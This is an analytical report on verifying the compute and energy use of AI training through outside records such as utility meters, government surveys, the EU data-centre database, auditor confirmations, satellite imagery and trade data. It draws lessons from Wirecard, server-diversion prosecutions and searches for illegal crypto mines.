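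The existing surveys contain little about individual data centres. On Form EIA-861, utilities report their yearly sales to broad classes of customer, such as commercial and industrial, so a data centre's consumption is combined with that of offices or factories. The power-plant surveys cover fuel use and generation at individual plants of 1 MW or more, so they could provide public figures for a data centre's own gas plant, although a data-centre operator that owned the plant would file those figures itself. These surveys have traditionally covered only plants connected to the grid, so they could miss an off-grid plant such as the one planned for Meta's site in El Paso.

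The data-centre figures that the US government collects may change under the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which President Trump signed on 3 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). The law mainly covers permits and who pays for new power infrastructure, but 商傳媒 reports that it also requires the US Energy Information Administration to revise Form 861 so that the regular energy statistics cover computing sites. Utilities fill in that form, so the new figures could come from their billing records rather than from data-centre operators.

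The value of those figures will depend on how much detail EIA requests. Suppose it asks each utility for one total, and a utility with three data centres reports 900,000 MWh. If the operators declared 500,000, 250,000 and 100,000 MWh, the verifier would know that 50,000 MWh was missing but not which site used it. A utility with only one data centre would in effect report that site's consumption. If EIA asks for each site separately, the form could be one of the best outside records of data-centre energy use in the country, provided the agency does not collect that part under CIPSEA.

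The definition of a data centre also affects which sites are counted. Legal 500's *BAAJA Blast Part 3* (2026) explains that the reporting section of the September bill covered customers, or groups of customers at one location, whose main purpose is to house computing, networking or storage equipment. The section left out equipment that supports a site with another main purpose, so a cluster inside a research campus or a factory might not count. The utility would also have to find out what its customer does, and might rely on the customer's own description.

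Utilities will supply another set of records through registers of large loads, such as the one PJM proposed in November. 商傳媒 reports that the federal energy regulator has approved a rule requiring utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more. The register would omit a 40 MW data centre, which could run about 40,000 H100s.

Ireland's Central Statistics Office calculates data centres' electricity use from the network companies' meter readings, without asking the operators. It found that data centres used 21% of the country's metered electricity in 2023. This total is stronger evidence than one compiled from company questionnaires, but Irish law, too, restricts the underlying records to statistical use.

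American legislators have mostly preferred to make operators report. Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a Pennsylvania bill under which each data centre would send the state's environment department a yearly report on its energy and water use. Two bills in Congress would go further and make much of the information public:

| Bill | Who would report | What would become public | Penalty |
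|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Oversight Act | Data-centre operators, to EIA | Ownership, energy and water use, and related costs | Up to $1 million a day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports |
| Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act | Operators of AI sites above 50 MW, to the Environmental Protection Agency | Yearly reports on environmental impacts, except confidential commercial information | A fine if a report is more than six months late, with no amount set in the bill |

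*New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes the first bill, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October. The bill would also make companies disclose whether a site's owners had signed non-disclosure agreements with public officials. This would help a verifier predict which records will be hard to get. *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) covers the second bill, whose 2024 predecessor would have let companies decide whether to report. Both current bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

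Either bill would let an AI regulator read a named site's figures, which Form EIA-872 as proposed would not. But the environmental bill's exception for confidential commercial information could cover the energy figures a verifier most wants. Large fines also would not make a false report easier to detect, so someone would still have to compare the report with the utility's readings.

### The European database

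The European Union already has a database of individual data centres. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, which implements the EU's 2023 energy-efficiency directive, applies to sites with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt. Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024, and since 2025 they have had to report on each calendar year by the following 15 May.

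Each report identifies the site and its operator, and gives the floor area, installed computing power in kilowatts, total energy use and energy used by computing equipment. It also covers water, reused heat, renewable energy, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The regulation does not require operators to report how many accelerators a site has, what type they are, or whether they are used to train models or run them.

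A verifier with the separate figure for computing equipment would not have to guess the site's PUE, but would still not know which chips the site uses, their number format or their utilisation. The server-capacity figure can't replace these details, because it comes from a benchmark for ordinary servers and does not convert into FLOP.

The public sees only totals and averages for each member state and for the EU. The regulation requires the European Commission and national governments to keep individual sites' figures confidential. The directive also requires operators to publish some basic information themselves, including energy use, but they may withhold anything protected as a trade secret. An operator that treats its energy use as a trade secret may therefore publish very little.

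Compliance has also been weak, with well under half of the data centres thought to be covered reporting in the first round. If a site is missing from the database, a verifier can't conclude that it doesn't exist or is below the threshold, because its operator may not have filed. Missing reports also make the published totals too low unless the Commission corrects for them.

The AI Office is part of the Commission, which runs the database and collects the figures for energy policy. Unlike CIPSEA, the regulation doesn't explicitly ban regulatory use of the figures, but it doesn't expressly give the AI Office a right to use them either. If the AI Office based a fine on a confidential entry, the company could argue that the Commission had misused the entry. No public case appears to have tested this argument.

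It would be safer for the AI Office to ask the developer for the report, because a developer that runs its own data centre has a copy of what it filed. The Office could compare that copy with the energy figure in the model's documentation, after accounting for the energy used by other work at the site. If the developer rented its computing, the cloud company or landlord would have filed the report, and the developer might never have seen it.

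National authorities may be better placed than the AI Office to check these figures. They can follow up with an operator that has not reported and, depending on national law, inspect its records. Electricity networks are also national or local, so the authority that collects a site's report can more easily find the utility that could confirm it. The regulation does not require anyone to check the report with the utility.

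### What is lost without measured figures

Researchers who can't see site-level data have to estimate it, and a single assumption can change the result by almost half. In *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026) estimated how much electricity 403 hyperscale sites used between May 2024 and April 2025. Hyperscale sites are very large data centres that mostly serve cloud and internet companies. To make the estimate, the team gathered each site's location and power capacity and checked the buildings against satellite images.

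The calculation is

electricity = number of sites × average capacity × hours in the year × load factor,

where the load factor is average power divided by capacity. The sites had an average capacity of 39.9 MW, so at full power all year they would have used about 141 TWh. Guidi and colleagues did not have measurements of the load factor at each site, so they tried four values for all of them.

| Assumed load factor | Estimated electricity use, TWh |
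|---|---|
| 0.48 | 68 |
| 0.58 (central case) | 82 |
| 0.663 | 93 |
| 0.70 | 99 |

The researchers chose a load factor of 0.58 as their central case because it agreed with a model of how power flows through a data centre and with a separate check based on PUE. Both offer reasonable support, but neither is a meter reading. The researchers' totals also leave out some sites. They compared these totals with about 120 TWh for all US hyperscale data centres, a figure implied by an International Energy Agency report, and concluded that their sample covered 56% to 82% of that electricity. Much of that range again comes from uncertainty about the load factor, and the 120 TWh is itself an estimate.

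Uncertainty about a single site's load factor is large enough to hide several major training runs. A data centre of average size in the study would use about 168,000 MWh a year at the lowest load factor and 245,000 MWh at the highest. The 77,000 MWh difference would power about 11 training runs of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation. Real sites can also fall outside this range, because Guidi and colleagues chose the four load factors to represent the whole group, not the extremes.

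Satellite images can't narrow the range of possible load factors, because a building looks much the same at half load as at full load. Form EIA-872 could, if it asks for both capacity and consumption. EIA could then publish a measured average load factor, and researchers could replace the four scenarios with one national figure. The average would still be a poor substitute for a reading from the site itself, since it could be too low for a data centre that trains models and too high for one that serves a chatbot.

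## How far can the record holder itself be trusted?

A utility's meter reading is better evidence than an operator's own report, but only if the utility passes it on honestly. Some record holders would lose money, or displease their owners, if a verifier caught a customer making a false declaration. An honest company can also unknowingly hand over a record that one of its employees has falsified.

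### What billing and metering law already protect

Billing already gives utilities and their customers reasons to keep meter readings accurate. A training run of 10^25 FLOP uses about 7,000 MWh on H100s at 40% utilisation. At an illustrative price of $70 per MWh, a utility that left the run off the bill would lose about $490,000.

Metering law adds outside checks. Many US states require utilities to keep meters accurate to within about 2% and to test them regularly, and tampering with a meter is a crime. At a site that draws 100 MW, a 2% error is about 17,500 MWh a year, enough for two such runs. Meters for very large customers are usually much more accurate than that.

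These protections apply to the bill, not to the separate statement a utility sends to a verifier. A utility could charge a data centre for 60 MW while telling the verifier that it drew 40 MW. The utility would still collect its full revenue, and the data centre would not complain about an understatement that helped it. A verifier should therefore ask for invoices and proof of payment along with the readings, so that a dishonest utility would have to falsify its accounts as well.

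Billing does not give this protection when a company like Google trains a model on its own chips, because no outside customer receives an invoice.

### Commercial, ownership and state dependence

A record holder is commercially dependent if it needs the customer's business. Data centres buy roughly a quarter of the electricity Dominion sells in Virginia, and the utility expects them to drive most of its growth. An existing data centre can't easily switch to another utility, so Dominion has little to fear from a dispute over one site. But a few companies decide where to build new ones, and a regulator that halted a large training programme could leave Dominion with substations that nobody was paying for. There is no sign that Dominion has misreported a customer's load. A small landlord with a single tenant would be under more pressure to misreport.

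A cloud company has a conflict of interest when it owns part of the developer it is supposed to check. Microsoft rents computing to OpenAI and held about 27% of the company after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, a stake that Microsoft valued at about $135 billion. If Microsoft found from its logs that OpenAI had under-declared a training run, reporting it could reduce the value of Microsoft's investment. A cloud company that develops its own models may instead be biased against customers in which it owns no shares, because it competes with them and could gain if a regulator delayed one.

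State control of a record holder matters most when the government itself is being inspected, as it would be under a treaty. China's central government owns State Grid Corporation of China, which supplies electricity to most of the country. If China had agreed to limit AI training, State Grid's readings would be the Chinese government's own account of its compliance. State Grid would also have less financial reason to bill a state-owned data centre accurately, since the state would keep any money the data centre failed to pay.

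Other governments might have similar doubts about American records. In Memphis, a city-owned utility distributes power that it buys from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation. A government can also order a private utility to keep a secret.

In one case from sport, a state-controlled record holder supplied false data. In January 2019 the World Anti-Doping Agency retrieved the database of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, and later concluded that someone had deleted and altered results before the handover. The agency could tell because a whistleblower had already given it an earlier copy.

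### What auditors learned from Wirecard

Financial auditors have long checked companies' figures with outsiders. If a company reports a large bank balance, the auditor can write to the bank and ask it to confirm the amount. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) sets the rules for these requests in ISA 505. The Australian version, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 505 External Confirmations* (2021), conforms with that standard.

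The standard makes the auditor, not the company, responsible for the whole exchange. According to AUASB, the auditor decides what to ask and who should answer, checks that the request has the right address and return details, and sends it. The reply must come straight back to the auditor. The case of Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003, shows why the address matters. Its auditors had sent confirmation requests to an address that belonged to one of the company's lawyers, according to Fortune (2020).

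If the company's managers refuse to let the auditor ask a third party for confirmation, the auditor has to find out why, reassess the risk of fraud and look for other evidence. ICAEW's *External confirmations in an ISA audit* explains that an unreasonable refusal can affect the auditor's final opinion. An AI verifier could adopt the same rule and inspect an operator more closely if the operator refused to authorise its utility to answer.

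ISA 505 governs how auditors request confirmations but doesn't require them in every audit. While revising the standard in 2007, the IAASB acknowledged that confirmations had not always been as reliable as people expected. Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, became the best-known example of unreliable confirmations.

Wirecard claimed to keep large sums in Singapore at the bank OCBC, in accounts managed by a trustee, Citadelle Corporate Services. In early 2016 its auditor, EY, asked Citadelle to confirm the balances. Wirecard's books showed about €150 million, but Citadelle's director replied that Citadelle had held no Wirecard money at the end of 2015.

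EY then asked Wirecard to explain. According to The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023), Wirecard's head of accounting replied that the trustee had meant only "direct cash" and promised another confirmation. Citadelle confirmed the €150 million the same day. By taking the discrepancy to its client, EY gave Wirecard the chance to get the answer changed. If a utility reports 20 MW when the operator has declared 60, the verifier should question the utility further before telling the operator.

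Citadelle's later confirmations were worse, because Wirecard, the client EY was auditing, had written them. Oliver Bellenhaus, a Wirecard executive who became the prosecution's chief witness, told a Munich court about forging bank statements and balance confirmations, which Citadelle then sent to EY.

The bank OCBC could have exposed Wirecard's fraud. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* cites people with first-hand knowledge who said that EY, Wirecard's auditor, did not check with OCBC between 2016 and 2018, when Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion there. A person briefed on the details said that Wirecard had no banking relationship with OCBC and that Wirecard's trustee had no escrow account there. Wirecard later said it had moved the money to the Philippines. In June 2020, banks there told EY that the paperwork was spurious, and Wirecard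 filed for insolvency after disclosing that €1.9 billion probably did not exist.

EY has argued that Singapore's bank secrecy law obliged it to rely on the trustee, and that even the most robust audit might not uncover such an elaborate fraud. But Germany's audit regulator, APAS (2023), found breaches of professional duty in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018 and took action against the firm and five auditors. The Independent's *EY fined over audits of failed German payments firm Wirecard* reports a fine of €500,000 and a two-year ban on taking new clients "of public interest".

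In September 2026 the judges in the Munich trial of Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, said they had found no indication that the business that supposedly generated the money was real, according to wallstreet-online's *Richter zerpflücken Brauns Opferthese*. Braun denies wrongdoing. The verdict is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

In January 2026, a Singapore court sentenced the trustee's director to ten years in prison for 13 letters that falsely confirmed more than €1.1 billion. The court found that the director had issued them to maintain a business relationship with Wirecard executives and an associate, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). The associate received six and a half years for instigating five of the letters, and both plan to appeal.

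Data centres have intermediaries like Citadelle. A landlord may pass on a utility's figures, and a compute reseller may pass on a cloud provider's. A verifier should ask the organisation that made the original measurement, even if secrecy rules make the intermediary easier to reach.

### When a supplier's own staff are accused

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people affiliated with Super Micro, an American server builder, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants allegedly used false documents to support that claim and displayed non-working replicas of the servers to get past both the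 manufacturer's own audit and a Commerce Department inspection.

One of the three, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that another, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges. The company is not a defendant, and prosecutors say its compliance staff were among the people deceived. If a verifier had asked those staff where the servers were, they could have given a false answer in good faith.

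A separate case in Taiwan involves staff from several kinds of record holder. In August 2026 prosecutors indicted a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two Super Micro sales managers, the head of a distributor and a project manager at a data-centre landlord, Chief Telecom. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports the allegation that they obtained approval to sell 130 servers to a local company while hiding that the landlord's site lacked the electricity and bandwidth to run them. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager over chips shipped to China* (2026), prosecutors say two of the defendants took unsuspecting colleagues to the data centre for the required inspection and then reported it as complete. Buyers in China received 74 of the servers.

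If the allegations are true, a verifier who counted the chip designer, server builder, distributor and landlord as four independent sources would have been badly misled. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that the landlord's project manager denies wrongdoing and told the court that the company was only like a landlord and that customers often move their servers. It also reports that the scheme was exposed when customs officials insisted on an export permit for the last 56 servers and the application contained false information.

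Electricity records might have exposed the problem before the sale. At eight chips per server and 2.12 kW per chip (the "all-in" figure for Nvidia's closely related GB300), 130 servers would need about 2.2 MW. The verifier could have checked the signed lease and the utility's connection agreement to see whether the leased space had that much power available.

### Which safeguards work against which kind of dependence

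The table shows how far six safeguards help when a record holder has a reason to protect the company under inspection.

| Safeguard | Commercial dependence | Ownership | State control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct channel from holder to verifier | Partly, because the customer can't edit the reply | Little help | Little help |
| Second holder with unrelated interests | Yes | Yes | Only if the state can't influence the second holder |
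| Sealed and certified meter | Yes, for the original reading | Yes, if an outside body certifies it | Only if other countries can inspect it |
| Readings signed inside the meter | Yes, against later changes | Yes, against later changes | Only if the state can't obtain the signing keys |
| Random checks | Yes | Yes | Only if foreign inspectors have a right of entry |
| Penalties for false confirmation | Yes | Only if they are large compared with the stake | No, since the state would have to punish itself |

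A direct channel to the record holder is cheap, and it forces a dishonest operator to recruit somebody there. This was not enough at Wirecard, because the trustee was willing to forward forged documents.

The value of a second record holder depends on whether both would lie for the same reason. Suppose a verifier thinks a utility and a server builder each have a 5% chance of sending a false confirmation. If their reasons are unrelated, the chance that both would do so is 0.25%. If both depend on the same customer, it could be as high as 5%. IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 505* (2018), the Irish version of the auditing standard, likewise refers to corroboration from a number of independent sources. For a Chinese data centre, an American supplier's shipping records would be outside Beijing's control, but they would not cover chips made by Huawei.

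Sealing the meter protects the measurement from tampering, though at large sites the seals also have to cover the transformers that scale down the current for the meter. To protect the readings afterwards, the meter would number each one and digitally sign it with a secret key before the utility's staff could handle it, so the verifier could detect a changed or missing entry. Neither the seals nor the signatures would reveal a second power line that bypasses the meter, so someone still has to inspect the wiring.

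If the utility also sent the verifier a cryptographic hash of each day's readings, the hash would expose later changes, as the whistleblower's copy did in Moscow. But the verifier could not use it to detect readings that were already false when the utility sent it.

Random checks make a false confirmation risky even when the verifier doesn't check everything. Suppose a utility confirms a site's electricity use every month, and the verifier compares three of the year's 12 confirmations, chosen at random, with data taken directly from the meter. If one confirmation is false, the verifier has a 25% chance of catching it. If four are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 75%. A 30-day training run might affect only one or two monthly figures, so a verifier who cares about single runs has to check more often.

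Equipment needs physical checks too. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but document checks as weak, because people can forge the documents. They consider remote video easier to stage or fake than a visit. In response to the Super Micro indictment, they recommend that inspectors confirm who they are meeting and test whether the machines work. They also propose "random return requests", which would require owners to send back particular chips at short notice.

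The fine needed to deter a false confirmation depends on how likely random checks are to catch it. If a record holder expects to gain $10 million from a false confirmation and has a 25% chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $40 million to make the lie unprofitable. It has to be much larger if the record holder owns a stake in the company whose disclosure it is confirming. A 1% fall in Microsoft's $135 billion stake would cost it $1.35 billion, so at the same odds, the fine for a lie that prevented that loss would have to exceed $5.4 billion.

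Prison sentences may deter the individuals who sign confirmations more than a fine deters their employer. But the trustee's director in the Wirecard case was sentenced almost eight years after issuing the last false letter, while a large training run may take three months. Penalties for a false answer also give record holders a reason not to answer at all, so the law should require a reply. In November 2026 Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained that Super Micro had cooperated only to a limited extent with an investigation into possible false declarations. The company says it has been responsive, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

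State control is the hardest problem because a government can influence the utility, the body that certifies its meters and the courts at the same time. Baker and colleagues therefore look for checks that would work against a state determined to hide a violation. They suggest devices that both sides have examined, including power sensors inside the data centre and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. Many of these devices still need to be developed and tested. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

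## Can outside records reveal a data centre that nobody declared?

A trustworthy meter reading helps a verifier only if the verifier knows that the meter exists. Suppose a country accurately declares data centres with 500,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s that would match a given mix of accelerators in computing speed), but also runs an undeclared site with 10,000. The undeclared site has only about 2% of the country's computing capacity, but it could reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and no check on the declared sites would reveal it.

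Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure that new chips go to those sites, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing. Inspectors can check the chips at a monitored site however few there are, and a treaty body could count new chips at the factory because few companies make advanced accelerators and their main components. But smaller hidden sites are harder to find because they look more like ordinary buildings.

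### What a hidden site looks like at different sizes

The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison for three sizes of site. The data-centre counts come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim and probably leave out many company-owned and Chinese sites.

| H100-equivalents | Steady power draw | Data centres above that power worldwide | Other customers with a similar load | Cooling visible from above |
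|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospital campuses | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | No separate estimate | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores | Air-cooled chillers, common on commercial buildings |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Millions of mid-size businesses in the United States alone | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container |

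Koopmanschap and Barten judge that verifiers could find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by satellite, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. A site of that size needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin. It comes from a single analysis using software that Joshua Clymer wrote to find data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this analysis alone and that intelligence agencies may do better.

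A utility can easily see a 10 MW load in its records, but not what the load is for. It could also be a cryptocurrency mine, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of those in the United States, with a combined capacity of about 10,275 MW. A load that stays flat day and night rules out most offices, but not cold stores or smelters, which also run around the clock. The rapid power swings of AI training might distinguish a data centre from these customers, if the utility had meters fast enough to record them.

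A cluster drawing 0.1 MW is hard to find because so many ordinary customers use that much electricity. If a screening test wrongly flagged 1% of a million businesses, inspectors would have 10,000 buildings to visit, perhaps to find one hidden cluster. Combining unrelated records would shorten the list. For example, a verifier could compare each building's electricity use with its registered purpose, since a warehouse that draws 1 MW is more suspicious than a hospital that does.

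Missing small sites matters more when the verifier has to enforce a lower limit on training compute. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s need more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP but only 29 days to reach 10^24. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A search that reliably found sites of 10 MW and above would leave some room for secret runs that broke a 10^25 limit, and much more for runs that broke a 10^24 limit.

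All these judgements assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone is, a verifier can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. For instance, an operator who generates power on site can stay out of the utility's records.

### How Epoch AI locates data centres

The research group Epoch AI runs a public database of large AI data centres, which it compiles without access to confidential records. According to its *Methodology*, researchers first look for possible sites in news reports, company announcements, social media posts and existing databases. They then study each site using satellite images, permits and company documents, and estimate its power and computing capacity.

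*The New York Times* alerted the group to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Researchers searched satellite images of Madison County, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. When images alone don't locate a site, a permit often gives its address.

Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation. To estimate the power used by the computers, the researchers count the cooling units, measure their fans and calculate

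computing power (MW) = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from equipment other than the computers. The researchers divide the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, to get the number of chips. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

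Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each in an image of one of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. The two figures are close, but Epoch AI adjusted its model using reference data, so this is a weaker test than a prediction made in advance. The group expects 80% of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, but it has made larger mistakes. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

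Coverage has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Data centers* says the database now covers 96 sites. On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's share of world capacity at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly. Koopmanschap and Barten used the earlier 15% figure, so their account understates what public sources can now locate.

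Most of the remaining 54% is not hidden. Epoch AI focuses on the largest sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. It warns that many data centres below 100 MW are missing and could together hold a significant amount of computing. Some local governments also don't put permits online.

Amazon's standard data-centre building casts doubt on the 10 MW limit, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling equipment to reveal a site. The building is roughly that size, with room for tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own accelerators, yet it has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI's researchers recognised the Mississippi buildings because they had read about them and knew what Amazon's buildings look like. Someone hiding a data centre would try to deny them both kinds of information. However, Epoch AI expects designs without visible cooling to become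 less practical as chips are packed more densely.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that data centres look different in different countries. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, substations may be indoors, so a search based on American examples could overlook them. The study compares images with company statements at a site in the Emirates and at xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and finds discrepancies at both. This supports using images to check announced projects, but it doesn't show that images can reveal undeclared ones, because the researcher already knew where to look, as with the thermal images of xAI's turbines.

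### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the world's AI chips, using sales figures, company accounts and analysts' reports. It found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the computing capacity by the end of 2025. Using the same dataset, Koopmanschap and Barten count 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, as traced to a particular company.

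Knowing who owns the chips narrows a search but does not give a location. It also does not identify the user, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company, not the developer that trains models on them. A verifier could ask each known owner to list its sites, then compare the number of chips at those sites with the number the owner bought. If a company had bought 500,000 chips and its declared sites held 450,000, it would have to account for the other 50,000.

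Koopmanschap and Barten use the 4.5 million chips not traced to a company to set a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. They attribute 1.12 million of the chips to China and the rest to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. They expect further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

That remainder is too uncertain to measure hidden computing. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April the group corrected an error that had inflated its "Other" category by about 1 million H100-equivalents. That error was about as large as all the hidden computing a verifier would be looking for. The bound also allows a hidden cluster ten times the size of the largest that Koopmanschap and Barten treat as plausible.

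### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch AI's estimate for a Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a useful test of the method in China, where outsiders have fewer documents to work with. *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, with 170 MW of power for its computers. That computing capacity is about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

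The researchers used small details in satellite images to work out when each building started operating. In March 2026, one building had vapour above its cooling towers. Another had new towers but no vapour, and a crane still stood over it, so they did not count it as operating. By May, its fans showed the coloured blur that moving blades leave in an image, and cars were parked outside, so they counted it. A local government notice about a completed inspection helped them forecast when the next building would open. Such notices do exist in China, though they are less detailed than an American air permit.

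Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that the estimate corresponds to about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It also describes two cross-checks. Epoch AI estimated that four densely cooled buildings, three of them operating, would have a capacity of 286 MW. The site's substation can supply 304 MW and its backup generators 230 MW. These figures are close enough that a large error in the buildings' capacity is unlikely.

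The images don't show how full the buildings are. Epoch AI assumed that 76% of the racks were in use, a figure reported for the wider Horinger development area. If every rack were in use, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. Epoch AI also inferred the type of chip from Huawei's sales. A year of electricity bills would show how much of the site is in use far better than more images would, but the utility would have to release the bills.

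The Horinger case shows how well outsiders can measure a known site, not whether they can find a secret one, because Huawei had announced the campus and construction began after an official ceremony in October 2023. A wider survey could check some of the national figures that China publishes. According to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), the country had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each at the end of September. If a satellite survey found 60, either the official count left out some sites or the two counts used different definitions.

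The computing capacity at which a site becomes detectable also depends on its chips. At 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, the Horinger site uses about 2.1 kW for each, roughly twice what an H100 needs. A hidden site with the capacity of 10,000 H100s would draw about 21 MW if it used Huawei's chips, and its cooling would be easier to see. More efficient chips would make the same capacity harder to detect. Nvidia's Rubin can perform about 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations as the H100 on the same power, so a 10 MW site filled with Rubin chips would have the capacity of about 35,000 H100s.

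### Chips that go missing on the way

Trade records can reveal that chips are missing before anyone knows which building they are in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The two countries' customs agencies recorded the trade separately, so a smuggler who misled the Malaysian agency did not necessarily alter the Chinese figure.

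The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 100,000 accelerators at the price implied by the US allegations about Super Micro's servers. But many servers contain no accelerators, and customs agencies may value goods differently or record another country as the origin. The mismatch justifies examining the shipments behind it, but it can't establish how many AI chips reached China.

Nvidia's checks on one company showed a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites press reports that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. The other roughly 50,000 could have been in storage, or in servers that Nvidia had not yet counted. Epoch AI's calculation allows that none of them may have gone to China.

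Such allegations add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought about 660,000 into China, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Much of that range reflects uncertainty about what share of smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI assumed between 10% and 80%, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

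A verifier could know the total number of chips precisely and still not know where they are. If 660,000 H100s were at one site, they would draw more than 600 MW, and their cooling equipment would be hard to miss in satellite images. If they were divided among 660 buildings, each building would draw about 1 MW, which would look to the utility like the power use of a hospital or a supermarket.

### What happened when utilities looked for cryptocurrency miners

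The search for illegal cryptocurrency mines is the closest precedent for finding an undeclared data centre. Miners run specialised computers day and night to earn digital currency, so an illegal mine has the same steady power draw as a small data centre.

Malaysia's main electricity utility, Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), has found many bitcoin mines that use electricity illegally. The authorities uncovered 13,827 such premises between 2020 and August 2025, a ministry told parliament, according to a press report on TNB's website. The losses came to RM4.57 billion, or about $1.1 billion.

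One of TNB's methods is to meter the transformers that supply a neighbourhood, as The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025) describes. The utility can then look for a gap between the electricity it supplies and what its customers' meters record. Suppose a transformer delivers 500 MWh in a month, the customers' meters add up to 420 MWh, and normal losses account for 25 MWh. The missing 55 MWh would run a 76 kW load all month. TNB also uses smart meters to detect tampering and keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspected premises to help it choose where to inspect.

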